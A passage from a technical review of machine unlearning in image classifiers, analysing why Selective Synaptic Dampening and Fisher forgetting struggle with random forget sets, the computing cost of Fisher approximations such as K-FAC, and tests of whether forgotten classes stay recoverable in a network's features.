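| 1% of the data | 100 | over 10% |
| 5% | 20 | over 50% |
| 10% | 10 | over 100%, which is impossible |
| 20% | 5 | over 200%, which is impossible |

If the forget set is a tenth of the data, SSD at α = 10 selects nothing and returns the original network. Lowering α doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all the ratios for a large random sample are close to 1. A threshold low enough to select many weights would select ones that matter almost as much for the retained images.

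Very small forget sets have the opposite problem. With 100 images out of 50,000, SSD can select a weight even though retained images supply nearly 98% of its squared gradient, and at λ = 1 it then removes at least 90% of the weight's value. Suppose a weight's squared gradient comes equally from 25 training images and no others. A random forget set of 100 images will include at least one of the 25 about 5% of the time. If it includes exactly one, the ratio is 20 and SSD shrinks the weight to a twentieth of its value, which also removes most of the weight's contribution for the other 24 images.

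An organisation could avoid the ceiling by splitting a request for 5,000 images into 50 requests for 100. But the method would then select weights by this much weaker standard for each request, and the damage would accumulate.

The ceiling applies to whole classes too. One class of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the data, so SSD with α = 10 shouldn't be able to forget it. Hatami and colleagues nevertheless used SSD to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes to zero. They must have used a lower threshold, compared the forget set with the retain set instead of the full data, or calculated the Fisher values differently.

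The last possibility matters because Lanyon and colleagues found a fault in the public SSD code, which they report biases the importance scores and makes the results vary from run to run. This would happen if the code squared each batch's average gradient instead of each image's gradient, a shortcut that van de Ven found in other software. The ceiling would then no longer hold. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for every forgotten image and 0 for every other image, and the forget set is a tenth of the data. Squaring each image's gradient gives a ratio of 10. With the shortcut, a mixed batch has an average gradient of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, while a batch of forgotten images has an average of 1, so the ratio is 100.

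Batching would help much less with a random sample, because its gradients don't share a direction that distinguishes them from the rest. The ceiling definitely holds in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, which squares each record's gradient separately. For a single record, the ceiling equals the number of training records, so it hardly restricts the method.

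### What SSD did to random samples

Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test in *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used SSD with α = 15 to forget randomly chosen sets of between 5% and 45% of the training images. The table shows the ceiling for each forget set and the average membership inference attack score for the forgotten images, in percent.

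| Share forgotten | Highest possible ratio | Original | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 76.92 | 76.92 | 74.84 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 76.32 | 76.32 | 74.13 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 76.08 | 76.08 | 73.54 |
| 35% | 2.9 | 75.81 | 75.81 | 72.34 |
| 45% | 2.2 | 75.96 | 75.96 | 71.88 |

SSD's scores match the original network's in every row, as does a second score based on predicted probabilities. Safa and colleagues suggest that the Fisher values were too similar. When 15% or more of the data is forgotten, the ceiling on the ratio is enough to explain the result, because no weight could have reached a ratio of 15. At 5%, a weight could have qualified if the forgotten images supplied over three quarters of its squared gradient, but evidently few weights, if any, did. SSD apparently left the network unchanged, and took between a third and almost half as long as retraining.

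The Vision Transformer results are harder to explain. With α = 25, SSD should have changed nothing for any of the forget sets, yet the scores moved slightly. For the 5% forget set, for example, the attack's score rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. Calculating importance scores from batches could explain this, but so could another difference between the runs.

Safa and colleagues also say that retraining "fails" to unlearn random samples from the Vision Transformer, whereas retraining on wrong labels and copying an incompetent teacher both succeed. This judgment is backwards, because the retrained network's score is the target. At 5%, the attack scored 38% and 28% on the two methods they call successful, compared with 85% on the retrained network, which suggests a Streisand effect.

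Foster and colleagues tested much smaller forget sets, of 100 random CIFAR-10 images. They report that SSD performed similarly to retraining. The table gives their results in percent.

| Network | Measure | Original | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Retain accuracy | 90.7 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| | Forget accuracy | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| | Judged members | 75.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Vision Transformer | Retain accuracy | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
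| | Forget accuracy | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| | Judged members | 90.8 | 91.8 | 85.5 |

They define good unlearning as matching the retrained network's membership score. By that definition, leaving the ResNet-18 alone worked just as well as SSD, since both scores are 1.6 points from the retrained network's. Leaving the Vision Transformer alone worked better than SSD, with a difference of 1.0 point compared with SSD's 6.2. The attack also classified more of the images as members for the Vision Transformer retrained without them than for the original, so it can't have been detecting membership in any useful sense.

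The differences on the ResNet-18 are also too small to measure reliably. SSD's membership score varied by about 5 points between runs. Estimating its average to within 0.75 points would take about 170 runs, according to the sample-size formula that Lanyon and colleagues give. The test therefore could not have shown that SSD forgot the 100 images, though this doesn't prove that it failed to forget them.

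SSD did change these networks, as expected with a ceiling of 500. Its retain accuracy on the ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, compared with 0.1 for retraining. Some samples evidently led it to shrink weights needed to classify the retained images.

### Fisher noise and influence unlearning

Jia and colleagues compared four methods for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and averaging over ten trials. Results are in percent, and average gaps are in percentage points.

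| | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Forget set judged non-members | 13.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.0 | 96.6 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Test accuracy | 94.4 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Average gap to retrained | – | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

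Fisher forgetting has the largest average gap of the four. Its gap in class forgetting was about the same size, 5.3 points, but was the smallest there. The two gaps mean very different things because there is much less to remove from a random sample. In class forgetting, an untouched network would have an average gap of about 50 points if it got every image in the forgotten class right and the attack classified all of them as members. Fisher forgetting closed about nine tenths of that gap.

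In random forgetting, an untouched network would be at most about 4.6 points from the retrained one, assuming it fits all its training images and matches the retrained network on test images. Fisher forgetting was therefore probably worse than doing nothing. Influence unlearning and gradient ascent were only slightly closer to the retrained network than 4.6 points.

The error rates also show that the noise was untargeted. After Fisher forgetting, the network misclassified 7.8% of the forgotten images and 8.0% of the retained ones. The retrained network misclassified 5.4% of the forgotten images and none of the retained ones.

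When forgetting a class, the Fisher code that Jia and colleagues used also removes that class's output from the network, which the other methods leave in place. This complicates the comparison with random data forgetting, because part of Fisher forgetting's success with classes may come from this step instead of the noise.

Pruning the network first greatly improved both methods in class forgetting but helped less here, reducing Fisher forgetting's average gap to 4.5 points and influence unlearning's to 3.1. After influence unlearning, the pruned network's accuracy on the forgotten images was 93.5%, almost the same as the 93.2% after retraining. But its accuracy on the retained images also fell, from about 100% to 94.9%, so much of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of accuracy.

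Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-100 is a harder test because the network relies more on having seen each image. The retrained network classified 75.2% of the forgotten images correctly. After influence unlearning, accuracy on these images was still 98.5%, and the attack classified only 6.6% of them as non-members, compared with 49.8% after retraining. Pruning lowered the accuracy to 94.0%, but an equally sparse retrained network had an accuracy of 72.4%.

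Influence unlearning moves the weights in proportion to the difference between the average gradients on the forget set and the retain set. In a random sample, the individual gradients point in many directions and largely cancel out, so the step is small. A small step is correct in a convex model, where removing a random sample changes the best weights very little. But a deep network can fit nearly every training image, including ones it would misclassify if it hadn't trained on them. The gradients on the images it fits are close to zero, so the step contains little information about what the network learned from each one.

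### Why the Fisher results conflict

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, Fisher noise lowered the ResNet-18's retain accuracy by about eight points. When Foster and colleagues used it to forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, retain accuracy fell from 90.7% to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 11.9%. The membership score averaged 46.6% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points, so it can't be used to judge forgetting.

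As with class forgetting, the most likely cause is the amount of noise. If the noise has covariance λF⁻¹, the settings that Jia and colleagues searched are predicted to raise the loss of a network with 11 million weights by between 0.0055 and 5.5. The effect ranges from almost harmless to completely destructive, so a poor choice of setting would be enough to produce the result Foster and colleagues report.

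Careful tuning doesn't always prevent failure, though. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 18 methods forget a random tenth of the training data, across nine combinations of five image datasets and two network types. Each method had 300 trial runs to find its best settings and was then applied to ten networks trained from different random seeds. Fisher forgetting did not produce ten usable networks in any combination, and influence unlearning did so in only three.

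Cadet and colleagues count a method as failed if it doesn't yield ten usable networks, so a failure could mean that runs crashed or that the networks were ruined. If the noise did ruin them, a setting tuned on a few networks may have been too strong for others. Either way, the benchmark provides no evidence that Fisher noise can forget a random sample. SSD was not among the 18 methods.

### How much is there to remove?

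One can object that these failures hardly matter, because a network that generalises well would classify most of the forgotten images correctly without having seen them, which leaves little to remove. Foster and colleagues similarly argue that weights which matter as much to the retained data as to the forget set probably hold general knowledge. They say that general knowledge, such as what a person looks like, does not threaten privacy, though knowing who a particular person is can.

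How much there is to remove depends on the data and the training. The table shows results from Cadet and colleagues for ResNet-18, in percent. Attack accuracy is how often a membership inference attack correctly tells forgotten images from test images, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Data | Measure | Original | Retrained | Influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Forget accuracy | 100 | 99 | failed |
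| | Attack accuracy | 51 | 50 | failed |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Forget accuracy | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| | Attack accuracy | 56 | 50 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Forget accuracy | 96 | 87 | 94 |
| | Attack accuracy | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Faces, by age group (UTKFace) | Forget accuracy | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| | Attack accuracy | 69 | 50 | 69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Forget accuracy | 98 | 55 | failed |
| | Attack accuracy | 73 | 49 | failed |

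As far as these tests show, the objection is right for handwritten digits, but it is clearly wrong for CIFAR-100, where training on the forgotten images raised accuracy on them by 43 percentage points. Where influence unlearning did produce usable networks, accuracy on the forgotten images stayed within two points of the original, and the attack was just as successful.

The difference between the first two columns also measures memorization. A network has memorized an image's label if it gets the label right when it trains on the image but usually gets it wrong otherwise. The extra 43 points on CIFAR-100 therefore mean that the networks had memorized a large minority of the forgotten images, or depended on similar images in the same forget set. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 images, retraining lowered forget accuracy by only 1.2 points, or about one image. A method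 could fail on that image and still score almost perfectly on average.

The images a network has to memorize are generally unusual ones, such as a cat photographed from an odd angle or a picture with the wrong label, because the other examples don't help much with them. A random sample contains mostly ordinary images, so an average over it hides the cases in which forgetting matters most. If the images are faces or medical scans, the people whose images are unusual have the most to lose from a failed deletion. Even when the network would have classified an image correctly without training on it, extra confidence in the prediction can reveal that the image was in the training set.

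Cadet and colleagues looked for images that are persistently hard to forget. The attack identified some CIFAR-100 images as training data in all ten networks after 13 of the 18 unlearning methods. But it also identified 10% of the forget set as training data in all ten retrained networks, which had not been trained on those images. Independent random guesses would have done this for about one image in a thousand. These images are probably just easy to classify, so the network is confident about them whether or not it was trained on them. An image is hard to forget only if the attack identifies it after unlearning but not after retraining, and the count of 13 methods doesn't distinguish such images from those identified in both cases.

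### Memorized images and Fisher information

Foster and colleagues designed SSD with memorization in mind. They cite research showing that networks memorize individual examples and that weights in later layers become highly specialised. They therefore expect some weights to matter for only a few images. If such weights exist, SSD could in principle find them. If 100 random images out of 50,000 are to be forgotten, a weight that matters for only one of them and for no retained images would reach the ceiling of 500.

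SSD measures importance at the end of training, when the network may already fit a memorized image almost perfectly. In the logistic model from the start, suppose the network gives one image's label a probability of 0.999 and another's 0.9, and both images have the same input value for the weight in question. The empirical Fisher information, which SSD uses, is 10,000 times smaller for the first image, and the true Fisher information is 90 times smaller. The forget set's importance scores will therefore come mostly from images the network fits poorly, even though it may have memorized others more thoroughly. As a result, SSD is likely to shrink weights used by difficult images and overlook those that store successfully memorized ones.

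Fisher noise doesn't solve this either. A weight that serves one memorized image may have almost no Fisher information on the retain set and so receive heavy noise. But weights that serve well-fitted retained images may also receive heavy noise, because the gradients on those images are close to zero. The network would forget rare images in general, including those it is supposed to keep.

### Training on the retain set works better

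The most successful methods in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues all train the network on retained images. Masked-Small-Gradients uses gradients from the forget set and the retain set to choose which weights to reset, then trains on the retain set. It ranked joint first for both closeness to the retrained network's accuracy and resistance to membership inference. Other leading methods don't try to find weights that belong to the forget set. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only retained images, was in the best group for closeness to the retrained network's accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. On CIFAR-100, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten images from 98% to 55%, matching the retrained network, and kept retain accuracy at 98%. The membership inference attack did no better than guessing, and fine-tuning was about five times as fast as retraining.

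Another leading method, Convolution Transpose, swaps the rows and columns of the network's convolutional weights, then trains on the retain set. The swap is the same whichever images the network should forget. It disrupts what the network has learned, and training restores whatever the retained images support. On CIFAR-100, the resulting network correctly classified 99% of the retained images and 53% of both the forgotten and the test images. On CIFAR-10 networks, Convolution Transpose also resisted a stronger attack that tests each image separately, using hundreds of networks for comparison.

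Fisher forgetting also disrupts the network, but it lacks the training that would repair the damage. SSD needs neither disruption nor repair when it can find weights to target, so it suits class forgetting better than random forgetting. In a random sample, a memorized image may depend on the same weights as many retained images. Retraining those weights on the retained images can separate the two uses, whereas shrinking the weights or adding noise affects both.

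Fine-tuning is not always reliable. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network for ten epochs, it still recognised 99.2% of the forgotten images, compared with 75.2% for a retrained network. Cadet and colleagues' results probably differ because of their settings, which they chose partly by how closely the network's accuracy matched a retrained network's, including on the forget set. An organisation that wants to avoid retraining can't choose settings this way, so the benchmark shows what a method can achieve with good settings but not how to find them in practice.

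Repeated requests are harder still. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods on a series of requests, using Tiny-ImageNet and a convolutional network. With random forget sets, accuracy on the forgotten images rose for all five methods as the requests accumulated. With whole classes, most methods brought accuracy close to zero for a single request but did not sustain this through the series. The paper calls class forgetting "an inherently easier task" and treats lower accuracy on the forget set as better forgetting in both cases. Lower accuracy is the wrong target for random samples, since a retrained network would still recognise many of the images, but the upward trend suggests that later requests had less and less effect.

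## What the Fisher calculations cost

Fine-tuning is usually faster than Fisher forgetting, and it usually does better on random forget sets too. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 in just over two minutes, while Fisher forgetting took 38 minutes on the same network and retraining took 42. Nearly all of the time in Fisher forgetting goes to calculating the Fisher information, and almost none to adding the noise. How long the calculation takes depends on which version of the Fisher information a program calculates and how.

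### Counting gradients

The full Fisher matrix of a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. The diagonal has only 11 million entries and takes up about 45 megabytes, the same as the network. It is therefore easy to store, but computing it can take too long.

The exact diagonal requires a separate gradient for every pairing of an image with a label. With CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and 100 labels, that is five million gradients. The empirical Fisher uses only each image's training label, so it needs 50,000. A backward pass, which calculates a gradient, takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass before it. By that count, the empirical Fisher takes as much computation as one epoch of training, while the exact diagonal takes about as much as 7 epochs with ten labels and 67 with a hundred.

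Real programs are much slower than this because they cannot use the graphics processor (GPU) efficiently. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a whole batch, but the Fisher information requires squaring each gradient before adding. As van de Ven explains, PyTorch's standard batch operations give access only to the sum, so the program has to process images one at a time. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bottleneck and mentions specialised software that avoids it. Memory then becomes a constraint, since separate gradients for a batch of 128 images would take up 5.7 gigabytes for a ResNet-18 and 44 for a Vision Transformer with 85 million weights.

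Van de Ven's timings show how much time is lost without batching. Training on his sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks took 627 seconds without any Fisher calculation, 817 with the empirical Fisher and 972 with the exact diagonal. Each task had only two classes, so the exact version needed just one more gradient per image than the empirical one. Those extra gradients took 155 seconds for 50,000 images, or about 3 milliseconds each. Training itself took about 0.24 milliseconds per image, less than a tenth as long.

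Squaring the gradients of whole batches reduced the total to 667 seconds. Calculating the exact diagonal on only 500 images per task took 668 seconds and gave 84.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 84.9% with all the images. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer images rather than a cruder formula. This is riskier for unlearning, because a sample of 500 images may include none whose predictions depend on a particular weight. Fisher forgetting would then add heavy noise to that weight, even if the predictions for other retained images depend on it.

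### Testing the count on Fisher forgetting

Foster and colleagues timed Fisher forgetting on data sets with 10, 20 and 100 labels, each with 50,000 training images.

| Forget set | Labels | Fisher forgetting (s) | Seconds per label | Retraining (s) | Fisher time ÷ retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 3,225 | 323 | 308 | 10.5 |
| A vehicle class of CIFAR-20 | 20 | 5,871 | 294 | 441 | 13.3 |
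| Rocket subclass of CIFAR-20 | 20 | 6,154 | 308 | 453 | 13.6 |
| Rocket class of CIFAR-100 | 100 | 28,744 | 287 | 1,805 | 15.9 |

The time is almost exactly proportional to the number of labels, as expected if the program calculates one gradient for each image-label pair. On CIFAR-100, this works out to 5.7 milliseconds per gradient. At that speed, a million images with 1,000 labels would take over two months.

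SSD took between 120 and 122 seconds in all four experiments, because the time needed to compute the empirical Fisher does not depend on the number of labels. Computing 50,000 separate gradients at 5.7 milliseconds each would take 287 seconds, more than twice SSD's total. SSD's shorter time is further evidence that the public code squares the gradients of whole batches. *UnAct* (2026), which uses SSD as a baseline, likewise sets an "importance batch" of 128 images for its Vision Transformer.

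### Slower than retraining, or slightly faster?

Jia and colleagues report that Fisher forgetting takes 0.9 times as long as retraining, whereas Foster and colleagues' timings put it at 10 to 16 times as long. Most of the difference comes from the retraining times. With a ResNet-18 and random CIFAR-10 images, retraining took about 2,500 seconds in Jia's study and 308 in Foster's, while Fisher forgetting took about 2,300 and 3,225 seconds, respectively.

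Foster and colleagues used a fast GPU (an RTX 4090) and stopped training early. Their retrained network classified 91.5% of the retained images correctly, compared with 100% for Jia and colleagues' network, so theirs was probably trained much less. Other studies report even longer retraining times. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) gives 82 minutes for the same type of network and data, and *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) gives 70 minutes on an older GPU, an RTX 3090. The table shows run times in minutes.

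| Study | Retraining | Fine-tuning | SSD | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | – | 2.0 | 53.8 |
| Jia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 2.3 | – | 38.2 |
| *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | – | – | – |
| *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* | 70.1 | 12.4 | 2.5 | – |

SSD took two to two and a half minutes in both studies that timed it, but it was 2.5 times as fast as retraining in one and 28 times as fast in the other. The speed-up depends on how long the retrained network trained, so the time for one training epoch is a better unit. In *Models Designed to Forget* (2026), SSD took 106 seconds on CIFAR-10, or 0.6 epochs, while SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, took 8.5 epochs.

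The figure of 0.9 also applies only to ten classes. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, Fisher forgetting took 8.9 times as long with 100 classes as with 10. With the same slowdown, Fisher forgetting would take Jia and colleagues about eight times as long as retraining on CIFAR-100, if retraining took as long there as on CIFAR-10.

### A correct diagonal for about one epoch

These run times are long because of how the program calculates Fisher information. Drawing one label per image from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate with a tenth as many gradients on CIFAR-10 and a hundredth as many on CIFAR-100.

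Li and colleagues describe an earlier result that saves even more time. If the labels are drawn from the model's predictions, squaring a batch's summed gradient and dividing by the batch size also gives an unbiased estimate. Each image's gradient then averages zero over the possible labels, and the labels are independent, so the products of different images' gradients average zero too. In the one-weight model with ten examples and p = 0.9, the squared sum averages 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, and dividing by ten gives the correct value of 0.09, where the training labels gave zero. The batched shortcut therefore fails because it uses the training labels, and a program can keep the speed of batching by drawing new labels from the predictions.

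This introduces random error, because each batch supplies only one squared number per weight. With 391 batches of 128 images, the estimate is typically off by about 7%. The error grows when the network is very confident. If it gives every training label a probability of 0.999, nearly all the Fisher information comes from unlikely labels, which the program draws for only about 50 of the 50,000 images, and the typical error rises to about 16%. This hardly matters to SSD, which looks for weights that are ten times as important to the forget set as to the full training set. But a forget set of 100 images fits in one batch, and the error would then be larger than the estimate. The exact diagonal is the better choice there, since 100 images with ten labels need only 1,000 gradients, which take about six seconds at the speed above.

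Li and colleagues also tested an estimate that needs no extra computation. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of the squared batch gradient for every weight. They used this average in place of the diagonal Fisher in six tests, covering uses such as pruning, merging models and continual learning, and it performed about as well.

Li and colleagues did not test unlearning, where Adam's running average of squared gradients could replace only F_D, the Fisher values for the whole training set. The average has the usual faults of batching with training labels, and it includes gradients from earlier weights. At Adam's default setting, it mainly reflects about the last 1,000 steps (Li and colleagues say 10,000, apparently by mistake), or two to three epochs of CIFAR-10. The forget set's values would need the same batch size and scale. Even then, batching would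 inflate SSD's importance ratios when the forget set is a whole class.

### What a stored pass saves

According to Foster and colleagues, the pass over the training set takes 84% of SSD's computing time. If an organisation stored the result, each later request on the ResNet-18 would need less than 20 seconds of computation. In their paper on the loss-free version, Foster and colleagues point out that the computation for a request then depends only on the number of batches in the forget set, which for 500 images is four instead of 391.

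The first pass takes longer on larger models. The Vision Transformer has nearly eight times as many weights as the ResNet-18, and SSD took 5.5 times as long on it, at 656 seconds. In the *UnAct* experiments, the importance pass alone took 1,248 seconds for a Vision Transformer with 224 by 224 pixel images, and the researchers left out the loss-free version on that network because of the computation required.

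Stored Fisher values also make SSD faster to tune, because they do not depend on its settings α and λ. *UnAct* tries 90 combinations of these settings on each ResNet-18 data set. Repeating Jia and colleagues' fine-tuning 90 times would take three and a half hours, about five times as long as retraining. Published run times generally leave out such searches, so methods that must start again for each setting look faster than they are in practice.

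### Keeping some of the interactions

The diagonal takes little compute because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher information of 1, and their inputs nearly always rise and fall together, so the off-diagonal entry is 0.9. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.019. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes them by about 0.001. The diagonal gives 0.010 in both cases, so a method that relies on it does not distinguish the harmful edit from the nearly harmless one.

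Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps many of these interactions without storing the full matrix. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, calls it one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning. Take a layer with weight matrix W and input a, and let b be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is baᵀ, so the Fisher entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of bᵢbₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent and replaces this average with a product of two:

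average(bᵢbₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ).

The Kronecker-factored approximation therefore needs only two small matrices per layer, A = average(aaᵀ) and B = average(bbᵀ). A Newton step multiplies a gradient matrix G by the inverse Fisher, which this approximation computes as B⁻¹GA⁻¹.

The activation-based projection methods use the same matrix A, apart from scaling. Multiplying by A⁻¹ reduces movement in directions where the retained inputs are large, so the step works like a gradual version of null-space projection. But K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and its assumption that a and b are independent can fail. If a = 2 and b = 1 for half the images and both are zero for the rest, the true average of b²a² is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of b² and a², which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

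*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) also uses EK-FAC, a corrected version of K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but makes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one. In the example above, this would give the correct value of 2.

Low-rank approximations instead keep a limited number of directions across the whole network. If the columns of G are now the gradients of n examples, one can approximate the Fisher matrix as λI + GGᵀ/n, where λ is a small constant. Its inverse is

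(1/λ) [I − G(nλI + GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ],

which requires inverting only an n × n matrix. The WoodFisher method in Jia and colleagues' influence unlearning reaches the same kind of inverse by adding one example at a time. But 1,000 gradients span at most 1,000 of a ResNet-18's 11 million dimensions, and the approximation treats all the others as equally flat. A step can then go far in a direction that matters to retained images outside the sample. McKinney and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that estimate curvature from small batches, which protect the model's behaviour on only part of the retain set.

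The table shows what each approximation stores for one of a ResNet-18's widest layers, with 4,608 inputs, 512 outputs and 2.4 million weights.

| Approximation | Numbers stored | Interactions within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | 5.6 trillion | All |
| Diagonal | 2.4 million | None |
| K-FAC | 21.5 million | Approximate, assuming independence |
| EK-FAC | 23.9 million | K-FAC's directions with measured strengths |
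| Low-rank, 1,000 gradients | 2.4 billion | Only in the directions that the gradients span |

### What the extra accuracy is worth

McKinney and colleagues compared the approximations used in their unlearning method, K-FADE. It takes the gradient that raises the loss on the forget set and multiplies it by the inverse of the retain set's Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the same as the Fisher matrix for the usual losses. They tested it on Phi-1.5, a small language model, fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, and removed the facts about a tenth of them.

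K-FAC and EK-FAC gave similar results, and both clearly outperformed the diagonal. The diagonal could still make the model's answers about the forgotten authors resemble those of a retrained model, but only with much more damage to the rest of the model's behaviour. This fits the two-weight example and suggests that the diagonal is a weak choice for calculating a step, even though Golatkar and colleagues had found it good enough for shaping noise.

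Fitting EK-FAC on the whole retain set took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning. Using K-FAC instead, or fitting EK-FAC on a smaller sample, was faster and lost little quality. With 900 samples, EK-FAC took about as long as a leading method that trains for ten epochs on the forget set. Retraining is again a misleading comparison, because here it means repeating a short fine-tuning run. Even the full EK-FAC fit would be very fast compared with training a language model from scratch.

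McKinney and colleagues also timed EK-FAC on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using 1,000 text sequences and eight H100 GPUs. The time grew roughly in proportion to model size, except for the step that finds the main directions of A and B, which took longer for the 7-billion-weight model than for the 14-billion one. The time for this step grows with the cube of a layer's width. The smaller model has wider layers (18,944 units, compared with 13,824) but fewer of them (28, compared with 48), so the step should take about 1.5 times as long. Wider layers also need more memory, and a single matrix for 18,944 units takes up 1.4 gigabytes. They split the matrices across the GPUs, and cite earlier work that applied EK-FAC to models with 52 billion weights.

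### A processor for dampening

SSD's arithmetic is simple enough to build into a chip. In the *FiCABU* processor, one unit multiplies matrices to calculate gradients, a second squares the gradients and adds them up, and a third compares the results with the stored training-set values and shrinks the selected weights. The second unit works 11.7 times as fast as the processor's general-purpose core, and the third 7.9 times as fast. These two units together use 0.44% of the system's power.

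Most of the energy saving comes from doing fewer calculations. The method starts at the output layer and moves towards the input, stopping once accuracy on a batch of 64 images to be forgotten falls to chance. It also raises SSD's thresholds in the earlier layers, which protects more of their weights. On CIFAR-20, with a ResNet-18 that uses eight-bit numbers, it used 6.5% of the energy that SSD used on a processor without the special units. It needed 11.9% as many multiplications, so less computation accounts for a factor of about 8 in the saving and the hardware for a factor of less than 2. Accuracy on the retained data was 93.1%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary SSD and 97.0% before unlearning.

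For face recognition, the method used only 0.0014% as many multiplications as SSD, which suggests that the edit rarely went beyond the final layer and left in place what the earlier layers had learned from the photographs. The stopping rule is also too strict for some subclasses. In software tests, the method left 3.8% accuracy on rockets, while Foster and colleagues' retrained network still recognised 10.7% of them as vehicles.

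The savings also depend on having the training set's Fisher values already on the device. These values take up at least as much memory as the network itself, and computing them requires a pass over the training data, which accounts for most of SSD's computing time.

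## What the edited model still contains, and how far the tests can be trusted

Importance scores are worth computing only if they identify the weights that hold the forgotten data. Most experiments can't show whether they do, because they compare whole methods that differ both in how they select weights and in how they edit them.

### Does it matter which weights change?

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, kept the editing method the same and varied only which weights it updated. They used SalUn, which trains a network on random wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. SalUn updates only the half of the weights with the largest average gradients on the forget set, a selection called a saliency mask. They compared this mask with the half of the weights that had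 the highest diagonal Fisher information on the forget set, a random half, and no mask. They made ResNet-18s forget one class at a time, using ten classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three random seeds.

The saliency mask, the random mask and training without a mask all reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Habbati and colleagues looked for what remained inside the networks with a prototype test from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025). The test bypasses the final layer. It averages the features (the 512 numbers that enter the final layer) of five images of the forgotten class, then checks whether other images of that class are closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes.

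Suppose a network's features place cats near (4, 1) and dogs near (1, 4), and an edit lowers the final layer's score for "cat" so far that the network never predicts it. Accuracy on cats is then zero, but the average features of five cat photographs are still near (4, 1), and the features of any new cat photograph will be close to that point.

The table shows the share of forgotten-class images that the prototype test recovered, in percent.

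| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Diagonal Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was almost as easy to recover as before unlearning, whichever weights the method had updated. Habbati and colleagues tested whether the results for different masks were within five percentage points of each other, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two results are equal. On CIFAR-10, the results were that close for every pair of masks they compared.

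The retrained networks may exaggerate the gap a little. They trained for 40 epochs and the originals for 182, and longer training tends to pull the images of a class into tighter clusters. This difference is unlikely to account for all 52 points.

The results on CIFAR-100 were less conclusive. Even the retrained networks scored only three points higher than untrained ones, and results varied so much between classes that a reliable comparison would have needed about 40 classes. Habbati and colleagues therefore relied on a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the features with labels for all classes, including the forgotten one. The masks were again equivalent by this measure, differing by at most 0.6 points.

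### Why the masks gave the same result

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to late-layer gradients. On CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four blocks and the final layer supply 92% of the forget set's squared gradient, so every mask would mostly change the same part of the network. But those layers also contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so their share would be about the same if the gradients were spread evenly. On CIFAR-100 their share is only 81%. The saliency mask also selects a larger fraction of the weights in the first block (67%) than in the last (48%).

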